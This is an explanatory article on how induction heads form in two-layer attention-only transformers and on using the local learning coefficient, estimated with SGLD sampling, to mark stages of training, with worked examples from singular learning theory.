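# Induction head formation and the local learning coefficient in two-layer attention-only transformers

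## What are induction heads, and why was their appearance called a phase change?

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. It continues a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. If a text contains "A B" and "A" turns up again, the head raises the probability of "B". Induction heads form in two-layer models and in models with billions of parameters. They are a standard example in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that field, uses them as a case study for features, for circuits and for phase transitions.

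Induction heads also appear abruptly during training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported that they form in a narrow window in which the loss curve shows a bump, and called this event a phase change. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked an estimate of the local learning coefficient through the training of a small two-layer model. The coefficient measures how freely the weights can change near their current values without changing the loss. The estimate levels off before the induction heads form and again afterwards. It is still unclear what the coefficient adds to older ways of tracking how a model learns, and the answer depends on the details of the circuit and the measurements.

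### Prediction, loss and attention

A language model receives a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 5,000 tokens, the vocabulary size in Hoogland and colleagues' experiments, would have a loss of about 8.5 nats. When the loss falls by 0.4 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens rises by a factor of about 1.5.

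Each position in the model has a vector that starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token, and every layer adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, in which one layer can write to some dimensions and a later layer can read from them.

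Attention heads move information between positions. Let $x_i$ be the vector at position $i$. From it a head computes a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$. To decide how much position $j$ attends to an earlier position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $j$ with the key at $i$, and a softmax turns these products into weights $A_{j,i}$ that sum to one. The head then adds to position $j$ the output

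$$W_O \sum_{i \le j} A_{j,i}\, W_V x_i .$$

The explanation below uses only two products of the head's weight matrices. The first, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{T} W_K$, determines which positions the head attends to, and the second, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what information it moves from them.

An attention-only transformer omits the feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, that ordinary transformers alternate with attention layers. This lowers performance but makes the model easier to analyze mathematically, because once the attention weights are fixed, the output is a linear function of the input tokens, up to a rescaling. Elhage and colleagues reverse-engineered attention-only models with one and two layers, and Hoogland and colleagues used the same two-layer architecture so that they could compare results.

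### The induction circuit

A tokenizer may split the surname Dursley into "D", "urs" and "ley". If the name has already occurred in a text and "D", "urs" appears again some sentences later, "ley" is a good prediction for the next token, even if the name never appeared in the training data.

The process starts at the first "ley", where a head in the first layer, called the previous-token head, attends to the position immediately before. It can do this using position alone, whatever the tokens are. It copies the identity of "urs" into the residual stream at "ley", using different dimensions from those that hold "ley" itself. The vector there now encodes both the current token, "ley", and the previous one, "urs".

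At the second "urs", the induction head in the second layer forms its query from the current token. It forms its keys from the dimensions the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at "ley" represents "urs". The query matches this key, so the head attends to "ley". Its $W_{OV}$ matrix then copies the attended token by raising that token's logit, the score before the softmax.

Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the later head's keys depend on the earlier head's output. A line of algebra makes it concrete. Write $e_i$ for the embedding of the token at position $i$. If the previous-token head attends entirely to its left neighbor, the vector at $i$ after the first layer contains $e_i + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e_{i-1}$, plus whatever the other heads contributed. The induction head's attention score from $j$ to $i$ therefore contains the term

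$$e_j^{T}\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{i-1} .$$

An induction head compares the current token with the token before the attended one. If the product of the two middle matrices has large values for identical tokens, the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The circuit contains no list of which tokens follow which. Elhage and colleagues checked this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where the statistics of English are useless, and their induction heads still attended to the right positions. When the current token has not appeared earlier in the context, these heads attend to the first token and contribute almost nothing.

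One ordinary attention layer cannot do the same, because the score between two positions depends only on the tokens at those positions and on the positions themselves. Suppose a head at the second "urs" attends to "ley". It must then attend just as strongly to a "ley" at the same position that followed "Ash" instead, since nothing at that position records the previous token. Such a head can learn from the training data that "ley" tends to follow "urs", but it has to learn each pair separately. The head could instead attend to the first "urs", which is easy to match. But the vector there contains no information about "ley", because information in these models never flows from later tokens to earlier ones, so the head would have nothing useful to copy.

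Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer attention-only transformer can learn only bigrams (which token follows which) and skip-trigrams, which are patterns of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier A makes C more likely after B. Skip-trigrams also produce characteristic errors. For example, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay".

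Induction heads can also form without K-composition. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, of a circuit that uses the queries to look up the position of the earlier "urs" and shift it forward by one. That circuit also needs two layers, as well as positional information in the residual stream. Their own models, like Hoogland and colleagues' language model, feed position only into the queries and keys, so K-composition is the relevant mechanism here.

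The textbook description fits the previous-token head better than the induction head. In a replication that Olsson and colleagues published alongside their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention scores of real heads in two-layer models with idealized ones. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the loss increase caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, exact matching of a single token recovered only about 65 percent, and matching on two preceding tokens added another 10 percentage points. Real induction heads evidently do more than follow the rule in the diagram, including a fuzzier kind of matching.

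### Four scores

To watch this circuit form, researchers compute three measures of the heads and one of the whole model's predictions at successive checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights.

The previous-token score is the average attention that a head pays to the token just before the current one:

$$\text{previous-token}(h) = \big\langle A^{h}_{n,\,n-1} \big\rangle .$$

Hoogland and colleagues average over 10,000 random sequences of 16 to 64 tokens, always measuring from the last position $n$.

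For the prefix-matching score, one takes $s$ random tokens and repeats them. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, give the formula

$$\text{prefix-matching}(h) = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A^{h}_{s+i,\;i+1} .$$

Position $s+i$ holds the second copy of the $i$-th token, and position $i+1$ comes right after its first copy. A perfect induction pattern scores 1.

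Researchers have had trouble wording this definition. Hoogland and colleagues describe the score in their appendix as attention from the second A back to the first A. But the circuit attends to the token after the first A, and a head that attended to the first A itself would copy the wrong token. The description is probably a wording error, because Hoogland and colleagues take the score from Olsson and colleagues, and their test sequences place a B after the first A, which would be pointless if A were the target. Olsson and colleagues corrected their own definition in two places after publication, and a sentence in their appendix is still muddled.

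Olsson and colleagues count a head with a high prefix-matching score as an induction head only if it also copies. In models of more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that attend to the right token but lower its probability.

The K-composition score comes from the weights alone, with no text involved:

$$\text{K-comp}(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\,W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}$$

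Here $h_1$ is the earlier head, $h_2$ the later one, and the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator contains the product from the attention term above. The score measures how far the second head's keys draw on the dimensions to which the first head writes. It is silent on what passes between them, and random matrices already score above zero, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the value expected by chance. They also looked at the eigenvalues of the matching term in their two-layer model. These were overwhelmingly positive for the induction heads, the signature of a matrix that pairs tokens with themselves. (A bug in their linear algebra library distorted the published diagram of composition scores, which they later corrected.)

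The in-context learning (ICL) score leaves the heads aside. With $L_k$ for the average loss on the $k$-th token of a text,

$$\text{ICL} = L_{500} - L_{50} .$$

Later tokens are easier to predict if the model uses what it has already read, so a more negative score means more use of context. Olsson and colleagues chose 500 and 50 somewhat arbitrarily, and other choices led them to the same conclusions. The score is a difference between two losses, so a model can predict every token better than another and still have the same score.

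### The evidence of 2022

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, with one run per model. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and they saved 200 snapshots of each over about 10 billion tokens. A series of full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, with only 14 or 15 snapshots each.

In every model with more than one layer, several measurements changed during the same stretch of training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. (For the small models the paper also gives 1 to 3 billion.) Before this period, the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats easier to predict than the 50th. Afterward, the difference was about 0.4 nats and stayed there until the end of training, with almost the same value in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply. The loss, which otherwise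 falls ever more slowly, fell faster for a while, which produced a visible bump in its curve. This is unusual, because most abilities that people find interesting in language models affect the average loss too little to be visible in the curve. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

Changes in the loss on individual tokens suggest that the models learned to copy from earlier text during the window. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they got much better at predicting the last token of "Dursleys", a name that recurs throughout. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

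All of this evidence shows only that the changes happen at the same time. It is suggestive because so many models agree, but Olsson and colleagues note that the window may be when a model first learns to compose layers, with induction heads as one of several results. Other details weaken the evidence further. Models trained on the same dataset read the same text in the same order, so their results are not fully independent, although the change also appeared in small models trained only on books. The small models' learning rate was still increasing over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the earlier of the two windows. And with 15 snapshots, two curves can easily seem to move together.

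The ablations are causal evidence. Olsson and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero, more than 50,000 times across heads and snapshots, and measured how the predictions changed. In small attention-only models, almost all of the ICL score came from the induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. Removing most other heads, if anything, strengthened the score. Removing an induction head also moved the losses on individual tokens back toward their values before the window, which ties the heads to the change in behavior as well as its timing.

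The team ran ablations only on the small models, and the results are harder to interpret in those with MLPs, because a head can matter through its effect on the MLPs. The ablations in the main results also kept every attention pattern frozen as it was in the intact model. A previous-token head contributes mainly by shaping the induction head's attention pattern, so these ablations cannot measure its main contribution.

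In another intervention, changing the architecture so that even one-layer models could form induction heads also gave those models the jump in ICL score. The mechanism found in the weights of small models implies that induction heads must help predict later tokens to some extent. In a 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that pass the test on random tokens also link words across languages or match abstract templates, which makes it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that they had only analogy and correlation to support the further claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

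### In-context learning without the copying

Later work has weakened that larger claim. Şahin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model using a method called Hapax, which suppresses the incentive to copy. Whenever a pair of adjacent tokens had already occurred in the context, they left the second token of the repeated pair out of the loss but kept it in the input. These are the tokens an induction head can predict, and they made up 31.7 percent of the training data.

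The Hapax model became much worse at copying, and its accuracy on repeated random sequences ended 66 percent below that of an ordinarily trained model. Only one of its 128 heads ever passed a prefix-matching score of 0.8, against 12 in the ordinary model, and that head's score rose gradually. As a control, the researchers trained another model with the same number of tokens masked at random. At step 5,000, the control repeated random sequences with 93.5 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for the ordinary model and 13.3 percent for the Hapax model. The drop therefore came from which tokens were masked, not from the smaller amount of training signal.

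The Hapax model could still learn tasks from examples when the answer was nowhere in the text, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". Over 34 tasks of this type, it averaged 19.5 percent accuracy, compared with 20.6 percent for the ordinary model. In some tasks, the right answer appears among the examples as the answer to a different item. With those cases excluded, the Hapax model averaged 22.1 percent and the ordinary model 15.1 percent.

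The accuracies are all low, and the main comparison uses only one run per condition, though two more seeds and a larger pair of models showed similar trends. Hapax also weakens induction but doesn't eliminate it. A stricter variant, which also masked near-identical tokens, did worse than the ordinary model on 17 of the 24 tasks where the difference was significant, but better on 16 of 26 when the answers were excluded from the examples. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that a model must abruptly form induction heads before it can learn from context in any wider sense.

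The experiment also shows that the ICL score mostly measures copying. In the Hapax model, the score got worse over training even as the model became able to do these tasks. When Şahin and colleagues computed the same difference only at positions that copying cannot predict, the sudden jump disappeared from the ordinary model too. The name "ICL score" is therefore too broad, though this matters little for a small attention-only model, where copying from context is what researchers hope to detect.

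### A description of curves

Olsson and colleagues used "phase change" to mean an abrupt change in a model's behavior that shows both in large-scale curves and in single heads, "perhaps analogous to e.g. ice melting". Physicists can say what distinguishes ice from water and at what temperature ice melts, but the 2022 account had no counterpart to temperature and no calculation to predict when the change would happen or how sharp it would be.

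The team defined the phase change window by the slope of the ICL score, so the jump in that score lies inside the window by construction. The rise in prefix-matching scores and the bump in the loss also lie inside it, which the definition did not guarantee. How abrupt the change looks also depends on the scale. In the small models, a window from 1 to 3 billion tokens takes up a fifth of the training run.

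They thought the shape of the loss might explain the phase change. The loss is a function of all the weights, and one can picture it as a landscape through which training moves downhill. They wrote that the phase change "must correspond to some very large feature in the loss landscape", but they called their thoughts on that connection superficial and did not measure the landscape.

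## What does the local learning coefficient measure, and how is it estimated?

The loss landscape has one dimension for every weight, or about three million for the two-layer model of Hoogland and colleagues. Some changes to the weights don't affect the model's output. An attention head, for instance, affects the output only through the products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, so doubling $W_V$ and halving $W_O$ leaves every prediction the same. Other changes do affect the loss, but very slowly at first. Both are forms of degeneracy, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much degeneracy there is around a given set of weights.

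The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter values give the same predictions. Watanabe's coefficient described a whole model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to the neighborhood of a single point in parameter space and proposed a way to estimate it for large networks.

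### Volume near a minimum

Write $\ell(w)$ for the population loss at weights $w$, the average over the whole distribution of text that the model could meet. Let $w^*$ be a local minimum, and take a ball around it small enough that no point inside has a lower loss. For a tolerance $\epsilon$, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is at most $\ell(w^*)+\epsilon$. As the tolerance shrinks, so does this volume, and for small $\epsilon$ it follows the law

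$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\Big(\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}\Big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, which is always a positive rational number. The multiplicity $m$ is a positive whole number, and the logarithm drops out when $m=1$. A lower LLC means the volume shrinks more slowly, so the landscape around $w^*$ is more degenerate.

Lau and colleagues also read the LLC as a cost in bits. Suppose someone has to specify weights in the ball precisely enough to keep the excess loss below $\epsilon$. The number of bits this takes is $-\log_2$ of the fraction of the ball that qualifies. Halving the permitted excess loss divides the qualifying volume by about $2^{\lambda}$, so the specification needs $\lambda$ more bits:

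$$-\log_2\frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}\;\longrightarrow\;\lambda \qquad (\epsilon\to 0).$$

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) defines its version of the coefficient by this limit. With an LLC of 50, each halving of an already small excess loss takes another 50 bits.

### Small examples

With only two weights, the volume is an area and the exponent is easy to find. The table gives the low-loss area for three losses, each with a minimum of zero at the origin. The area is measured within the square where both weights are between −1 and 1, which has a total area of 4.

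| Loss | Area with loss up to 0.01 | Area with loss up to 0.0001 | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| $w_1^4+w_2^4$ | 0.37 | 0.037 | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2w_2^4$ | 2.13 | 0.76 | 1/4 |

For $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the low-loss region is a disk of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Its area is $\pi\epsilon$, so the exponent is 1. For $w_1^4+w_2^4$, the region extends to $\epsilon^{1/4}$ in each direction, so its area is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$. The loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ is zero along both axes, so the low-loss region is a cross that extends to the edge of the square. Its area is $8\epsilon^{1/4}-4\epsilon^{1/2}$, and the first term dominates for small $\epsilon$. A multiplicity above 1 can arise when two weights are equally degenerate. For $w_1^2w_2^2$, the area is $4\sqrt{\epsilon}+2\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\ln(1/\epsilon)$, which gives an LLC of 1/2 with $m=2$.

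If the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, the LLC is the sum of each weight's contribution. A weight that enters quadratically contributes 1/2, one that enters at the fourth power contributes 1/4, and an unused weight contributes 0. So $w_1^2+w_2^2$ has an LLC of 1 even with a third, unused weight, and $w_1^2+w_2^4+w_3^4$ also has an LLC of 1. If all $d$ weights enter quadratically, the LLC reaches its maximum, $d/2$. This is why people often describe twice the LLC as an effective number of parameters, though it need not be a whole number.

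The same counting works in some real networks. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied two-layer networks whose hidden neurons square their input. One can multiply a neuron's input weights by any factor $s$ and divide its output weights by $s^2$ without changing what the network computes. A neuron with $d$ input weights and $p$ output weights therefore has one redundant direction, and in the generic case it contributes $(d+p-1)/2$ to the LLC. (Once there are enough neurons to represent every possible output, adding more of them no longer raises it.)

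### Why a broad basin is the wrong picture

A valley can widen without changing its LLC. Lowering both $a$ and $b$ from 1 to 0.01 in the loss $a\,w_1^2+b\,w_2^2$ makes the low-loss region, an ellipse of area $\pi\epsilon/\sqrt{ab}$, a hundred times larger at every tolerance $\epsilon$. The area still halves whenever $\epsilon$ halves, so the LLC is still 1. Only the constant $c$ changes. Hoogland and colleagues advise against the phrase "basin broadness" for this reason.

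The standard tool for measuring flatness is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At the origin, the Hessians of $w_1^4+w_2^4$ and $w_1^2w_2^4$ are both zero, so no quantity computed from them, such as the trace, rank or largest eigenvalue, can distinguish the two functions, even though their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4. The rank shows how many directions have no curvature, but it can't distinguish a weight that enters at the fourth power from an unused one. The Hessian also depends on the units used for the weights, whereas the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, as Lau and colleagues prove.

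### From volume to average loss

Nobody can measure $V(\epsilon)$ directly in three million dimensions. However, the exponent also determines the average loss of weights sampled at random near $w^*$, which is much easier to measure. Suppose one samples weights with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta x}$, where $x$ is their excess loss and the number $n\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favors low losses. When $m=1$, the volume of weights with excess loss close to $x$ is proportional to $x^{\lambda-1}$, the derivative of $x^{\lambda}$ up to a constant. The average excess loss is then

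$$\frac{\int_0^\infty x\cdot x^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta x}\,dx}{\int_0^\infty x^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta x}\,dx}=\frac{\lambda}{n\beta}.$$

Multiplying the samples' average excess loss by $n\beta$ gives the LLC. This works only if $n\beta$ is large enough that nearly all samples have losses small enough for the volume law to hold.

Lau and colleagues took a different route, through a quantity from Bayesian statistics called the free energy, and arrived at the same estimator:

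$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_n(w)\big]-\ell_n(w^*)\Big).$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples of data, which stands in for the population loss. The expectation is an average over the localized posterior,

$$p(w)\propto\exp\Big\{-n\beta\,\ell_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big\}.$$

The second term replaces the ball from the definition. It pulls the sampled weights toward $w^*$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull. Researchers substitute checkpoints from throughout training for $w^*$ in this formula, although a checkpoint is rarely a minimum.

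### The sampler

To draw from this distribution, Lau and colleagues use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. A chain starts at the checkpoint and repeats the step

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{batch}}(w_t)+\gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\Big)+\sqrt{\eta}\;\xi_t .$$

The gradient comes from a small batch of data, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\xi_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction. The first term in the brackets moves the weights toward lower loss, the second pulls them back toward the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them from settling. Without the minus sign, the chain would climb the loss and move away from the checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues' appendix omits that sign and has $\gamma/2$ instead of $\gamma$. This is evidently a misprint, since they follow Lau and colleagues' method,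 whose published formula descends the loss.

Hoogland and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 21.7 for their two-layer model. The theoretically recommended $\beta$ is $1/\log n$, which would make $n\beta$ about 72,000 when $n$ is one million. A higher $n\beta$ keeps the samples at lower losses, closer to the situation the theory describes, but it requires a tiny step size to keep the update stable. The gradient then outweighs the noise, so the chains need larger batches and many more steps to explore. Hoogland and colleagues therefore replaced $n$ with the batch size, 100, which gives $100/\ln 100=21.7$.

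They set the spring's stiffness $\gamma$ to 100, so a weight with no effect on the loss would wander about $1/\sqrt{\gamma}=0.1$ from its starting value. If the spring is too weak, a chain can move to a nearby minimum with lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. If it is too stiff, the chain barely explores the loss landscape.

The step size $\eta$ was 0.001. At each step, the localizing term reduces a weight's displacement by a fraction $\eta\gamma/2$, or 5 percent, so the chain's position depends little on its starting point after a few dozen steps in the flattest directions and sooner in steeper ones. With smaller steps, the chain might still be drifting when it ends, and much larger steps make it diverge.

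Each estimate used 20 independent chains of 200 steps, averaging 4,000 losses. To save computation, the team measured each loss on the same batch used to compute the gradient. They also reset the random seed for every checkpoint, so all checkpoints received the same batches and noise. In their tests, reusing the seed smoothed the curve without changing its overall shape.

They chose such settings by trying a grid of values and checking whether the running estimate leveled off, first at a late checkpoint and then at some earlier ones, where sampling can be less stable. This is still the usual procedure. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which needs samples from the same kind of distribution, leaves the robustness of such tuning to future work.

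Estimating the LLC at every checkpoint of the two-layer model took about 200 GPU-hours, compared with about 6 for training it. One estimate takes 4,000 gradient steps, while the whole training run took 50,000. By using fewer chains, the team later reduced the estimation time to about 2 hours per run on a TPU, Google's specialized AI chip.

Dividing an estimated LLC by $n\beta$ gives the average increase in loss from the checkpoint to the sampled weights. Here $n\beta = 21.7$, so an estimate of 10 corresponds to an increase of $10/21.7=0.46$ nats per token. That is slightly larger than the ICL score of Olsson and colleagues' trained models, which is about 0.4 nats in magnitude.

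### How curvature gets back in

Curvature has no effect on the LLC, but it does affect the estimate. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the estimator's exact value for a quadratic loss. If $\mu_i$ is the curvature in the $i$-th independent direction, then

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\frac{n\beta\,\mu_i}{n\beta\,\mu_i+\gamma}.$$

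A direction contributes its full 1/2 only if $n\beta\,\mu_i$ is much larger than $\gamma$. With the settings for the two-layer model, a direction of curvature $100/21.7=4.6$ contributes only 1/4. Far below that value, the contribution is proportional to the curvature, so a broader valley lowers the estimate. When the estimated LLC rises during training, either the landscape has become less degenerate or some directions of low curvature have become more curved, and we cannot tell which from the estimate alone.

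The formula also implies that estimates are comparable only when they are made with the same settings. Hoogland and colleagues used $\gamma=300$ for a one-layer model, so the heights of their one-layer and two-layer curves are not comparable. *Patterning* (2026) samples around small language models with $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$, which sets the curvature threshold at 10.

Ji and colleagues tested whether the estimate stops depending on $n\beta$ once $n\beta$ is large enough. They used Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, and computed the curvatures for each of its 144 attention heads and MLPs on a bracket-matching task. The curvatures showed no gap between directions that matter and directions that do not, so the quadratic part of the estimate kept growing as they raised $n\beta/\gamma$, up to the highest values they tried.

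They also found that, with standard settings, the SGLD chains moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only that pull. Estimates made with standard settings at that scale are therefore only loosely local.

The two-layer model seems to have the same problem. Hoogland and colleagues' estimate rises by about 58 over training. Unless it started below zero, the weights sampled around the final checkpoint must have an average loss at least 2.7 nats higher than the checkpoint's. Training lowered the loss by only about 4.5 nats, so the sampled weights give up more than half of that improvement on average. The estimate is still a reproducible measure of how badly random perturbations damage the model, but it is far from the small-$\epsilon$ limit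 in which the LLC is defined.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the penalty that keeps samples near the trained weights "ad-hoc" and instead estimates the volume of the region where a network's behavior stays nearly the same. This method needs few samples, but it gives the volume at a chosen tolerance rather than the exponent that describes how volume scales with tolerance.

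### Checks where the true value is known

The only general way to compute an LLC exactly is resolution of singularities, a procedure from algebraic geometry that is intractable for most networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) lists reduced-rank regression, deep linear networks and some three-layer networks, but not transformers, as the networks with known values. It also adds upper bounds for a wider class of three-layer networks. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) derives further exact values and proposes comparing SGLD estimates with them.

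Most tests of the estimator use deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with nothing nonlinear between them. Such a network computes the product of its matrices, and many different stacks have the same product, so its loss landscape is highly degenerate. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched the theoretical values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. The match was equally good at minima they constructed and at minima found by training.

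That test was limited because Lau and colleagues generated the weights at random and compared each estimate with the lowest LLC of any minimum of the network, which is only a lower bound on the true LLC at those weights. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) constructed minima whose own LLC they could calculate, including some of the most degenerate minima the network has and others that were less degenerate. They then compared five samplers, including plain SGLD.

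Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at the less degenerate minima but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. In networks of about 10 million parameters, its average error came close to zero only at step sizes where a significant fraction of runs diverged. A variant with RMSProp preconditioning, which sets each weight's step size according to the size of its recent gradients, gave the best results in large networks. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, although its estimates were somewhat too high at the less degenerate minima, for reasons that Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. Some later work on stages in training, such as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), also uses a preconditioned sampler.

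None of these results has a theoretical guarantee. Proofs that SGLD converges to the right distribution generally assume that the gradient of the loss grows no faster than linearly with distance. In a deep linear network with $N$ layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so the assumption fails for networks with two or more layers. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard explaining the samplers' success as an open theoretical problem.

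It is also unclear how far that success carries over to language models. The benchmark used a million data points, the theoretically recommended $\beta$, a spring of stiffness 1 and chains of 50,000 steps, with the first 90 percent of steps discarded. For a quadratic loss, a direction would count almost fully towards the benchmark's estimate if its curvature were well above 0.00001, but with the two-layer model's settings the curvature has to be well above 4.6. Good estimates in the benchmark are evidence that SGLD can explore a degenerate landscape, but they do not validate the values that Hoogland and colleagues obtained.

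Hitchcock and Hoogland also tested plain and preconditioned SGLD on the weights of one head in a four-layer attention-only transformer language model. The true coefficient is unknown for this model, so they could only check whether the estimates were consistent. Across step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003, which include the 0.001 used by Hoogland and colleagues, only the preconditioned sampler produced consistent curves over training. When the step size was too large, the preconditioned sampler failed visibly, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers.

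Wang and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee the accuracy of estimated LLCs in transformers, but they believe that if one estimate is higher than another, the true value is probably higher too. The benchmark gives this some support. In larger networks, the preconditioned samplers gave estimates in the right order even at step sizes too small to give accurate values, while plain SGLD kept the right order over a narrower range of step sizes. There is a little evidence from transformers as well. The theory assumes independent samples, but the loss in these experiments averages over overlapping stretches of the same sequence. When Hoogland and colleagues corrected for this in a transformer trained on linear regression, the estimates for the checkpoints stayed in the same order.

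Under the quadratic formula, the estimates could still rank two models in the wrong order. If one model has 10 directions of curvature 100, another has 100 directions of curvature 0.1, and all other directions are flat, their true LLCs are 5 and 50. With the settings for the two-layer model, the estimates would be about 4.8 and 1.1. Successive checkpoints of one training run are unlikely to differ this much, so the ordering is more trustworthy between them than between different models.

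## Why should a plateau in the learning coefficient mark a stage boundary?

Hoogland and colleagues divide training into stages at the points where the estimated LLC stops changing. They base this on a theorem from Bayesian statistics, in which Watanabe proved how the best tradeoff between low loss and high degeneracy shifts as the amount of data grows. The theorem describes Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent, and it applies to minima of the loss, whereas mid-training checkpoints usually aren't minima. Both differences affect how strongly a plateau supports a stage boundary.

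### A trade-off between loss and degeneracy

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It starts from a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability distribution over all possible weights. After $n$ samples it has a posterior proportional to $e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\varphi(w)$, which favors weights that predicted those samples well. The posterior probability of a region $U$ is proportional to $e^{-F_n(U)}$, where

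$$F_n(U)=-\log\int_U e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

is the region's local free energy. Most of the posterior lies in the region with the lowest free energy.

For a region around a local minimum $w^*$, Watanabe's free energy formula gives

$$F_n(U)=n\,\ell_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1).$$

The first term measures how well the minimum fits the data. The second comes from the volume law. Factoring out $e^{-n\ell_n(w^*)}$ leaves an integral of roughly $\int e^{-nx}x^{\lambda-1}dx$, where $x$ is the excess loss. This integral is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, so its negative logarithm is $\lambda\log n$ plus a constant. A more degenerate minimum has more low-loss weights around it, so its second term is smaller. The third term involves the multiplicity $m$, and the last stays bounded as $n$ grows and includes the prior's influence.

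The loss term grows in proportion to $n$ and the LLC term only with $\log n$, so loss matters more as data accumulate. Suppose minimum A has a loss 0.1 higher than minimum B but an LLC 10 lower. If we ignore the smaller terms, their free energies are equal when $0.1\,n=10\log n$, at about $n=647$.

| Samples | A's penalty for higher loss, $0.1\,n$ | B's penalty for higher LLC, $10\log n$ | Posterior odds |
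|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50.0 | 62.1 | 190,000 to 1 for A |
| 600 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 53 to 1 for A |
| 647 | 64.7 | 64.7 | even |
| 700 | 70.0 | 65.5 | 89 to 1 for B |
| 800 | 80.0 | 66.8 | 520,000 to 1 for B |

Until the crossing, the posterior concentrates on the more degenerate minimum despite its higher loss. It then shifts abruptly to the less degenerate one, even though neither minimum has changed.

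### From crossings to plateaus

Now add a third minimum, C, with a loss 0.02 below B's and an LLC 10 above it. The posterior moves from B to C at about $n=4{,}170$, and between the two crossings it stays near B. The singular learning process is a sequence of such moves. In this example, each one lowers the loss and raises the LLC, and the terms of the exchange get worse. The move from A to B lowers the loss by 0.01 for each unit of LLC, and the move from B to C by only 0.002. If the second exchange were the better one, the posterior would go straight from A to C and never concentrate near B. (Hoogland and colleagues at one point describe the process as a sequence of "increasingly degenerate neighborhoods", but their formula and their illustration of it have the LLC rising.)

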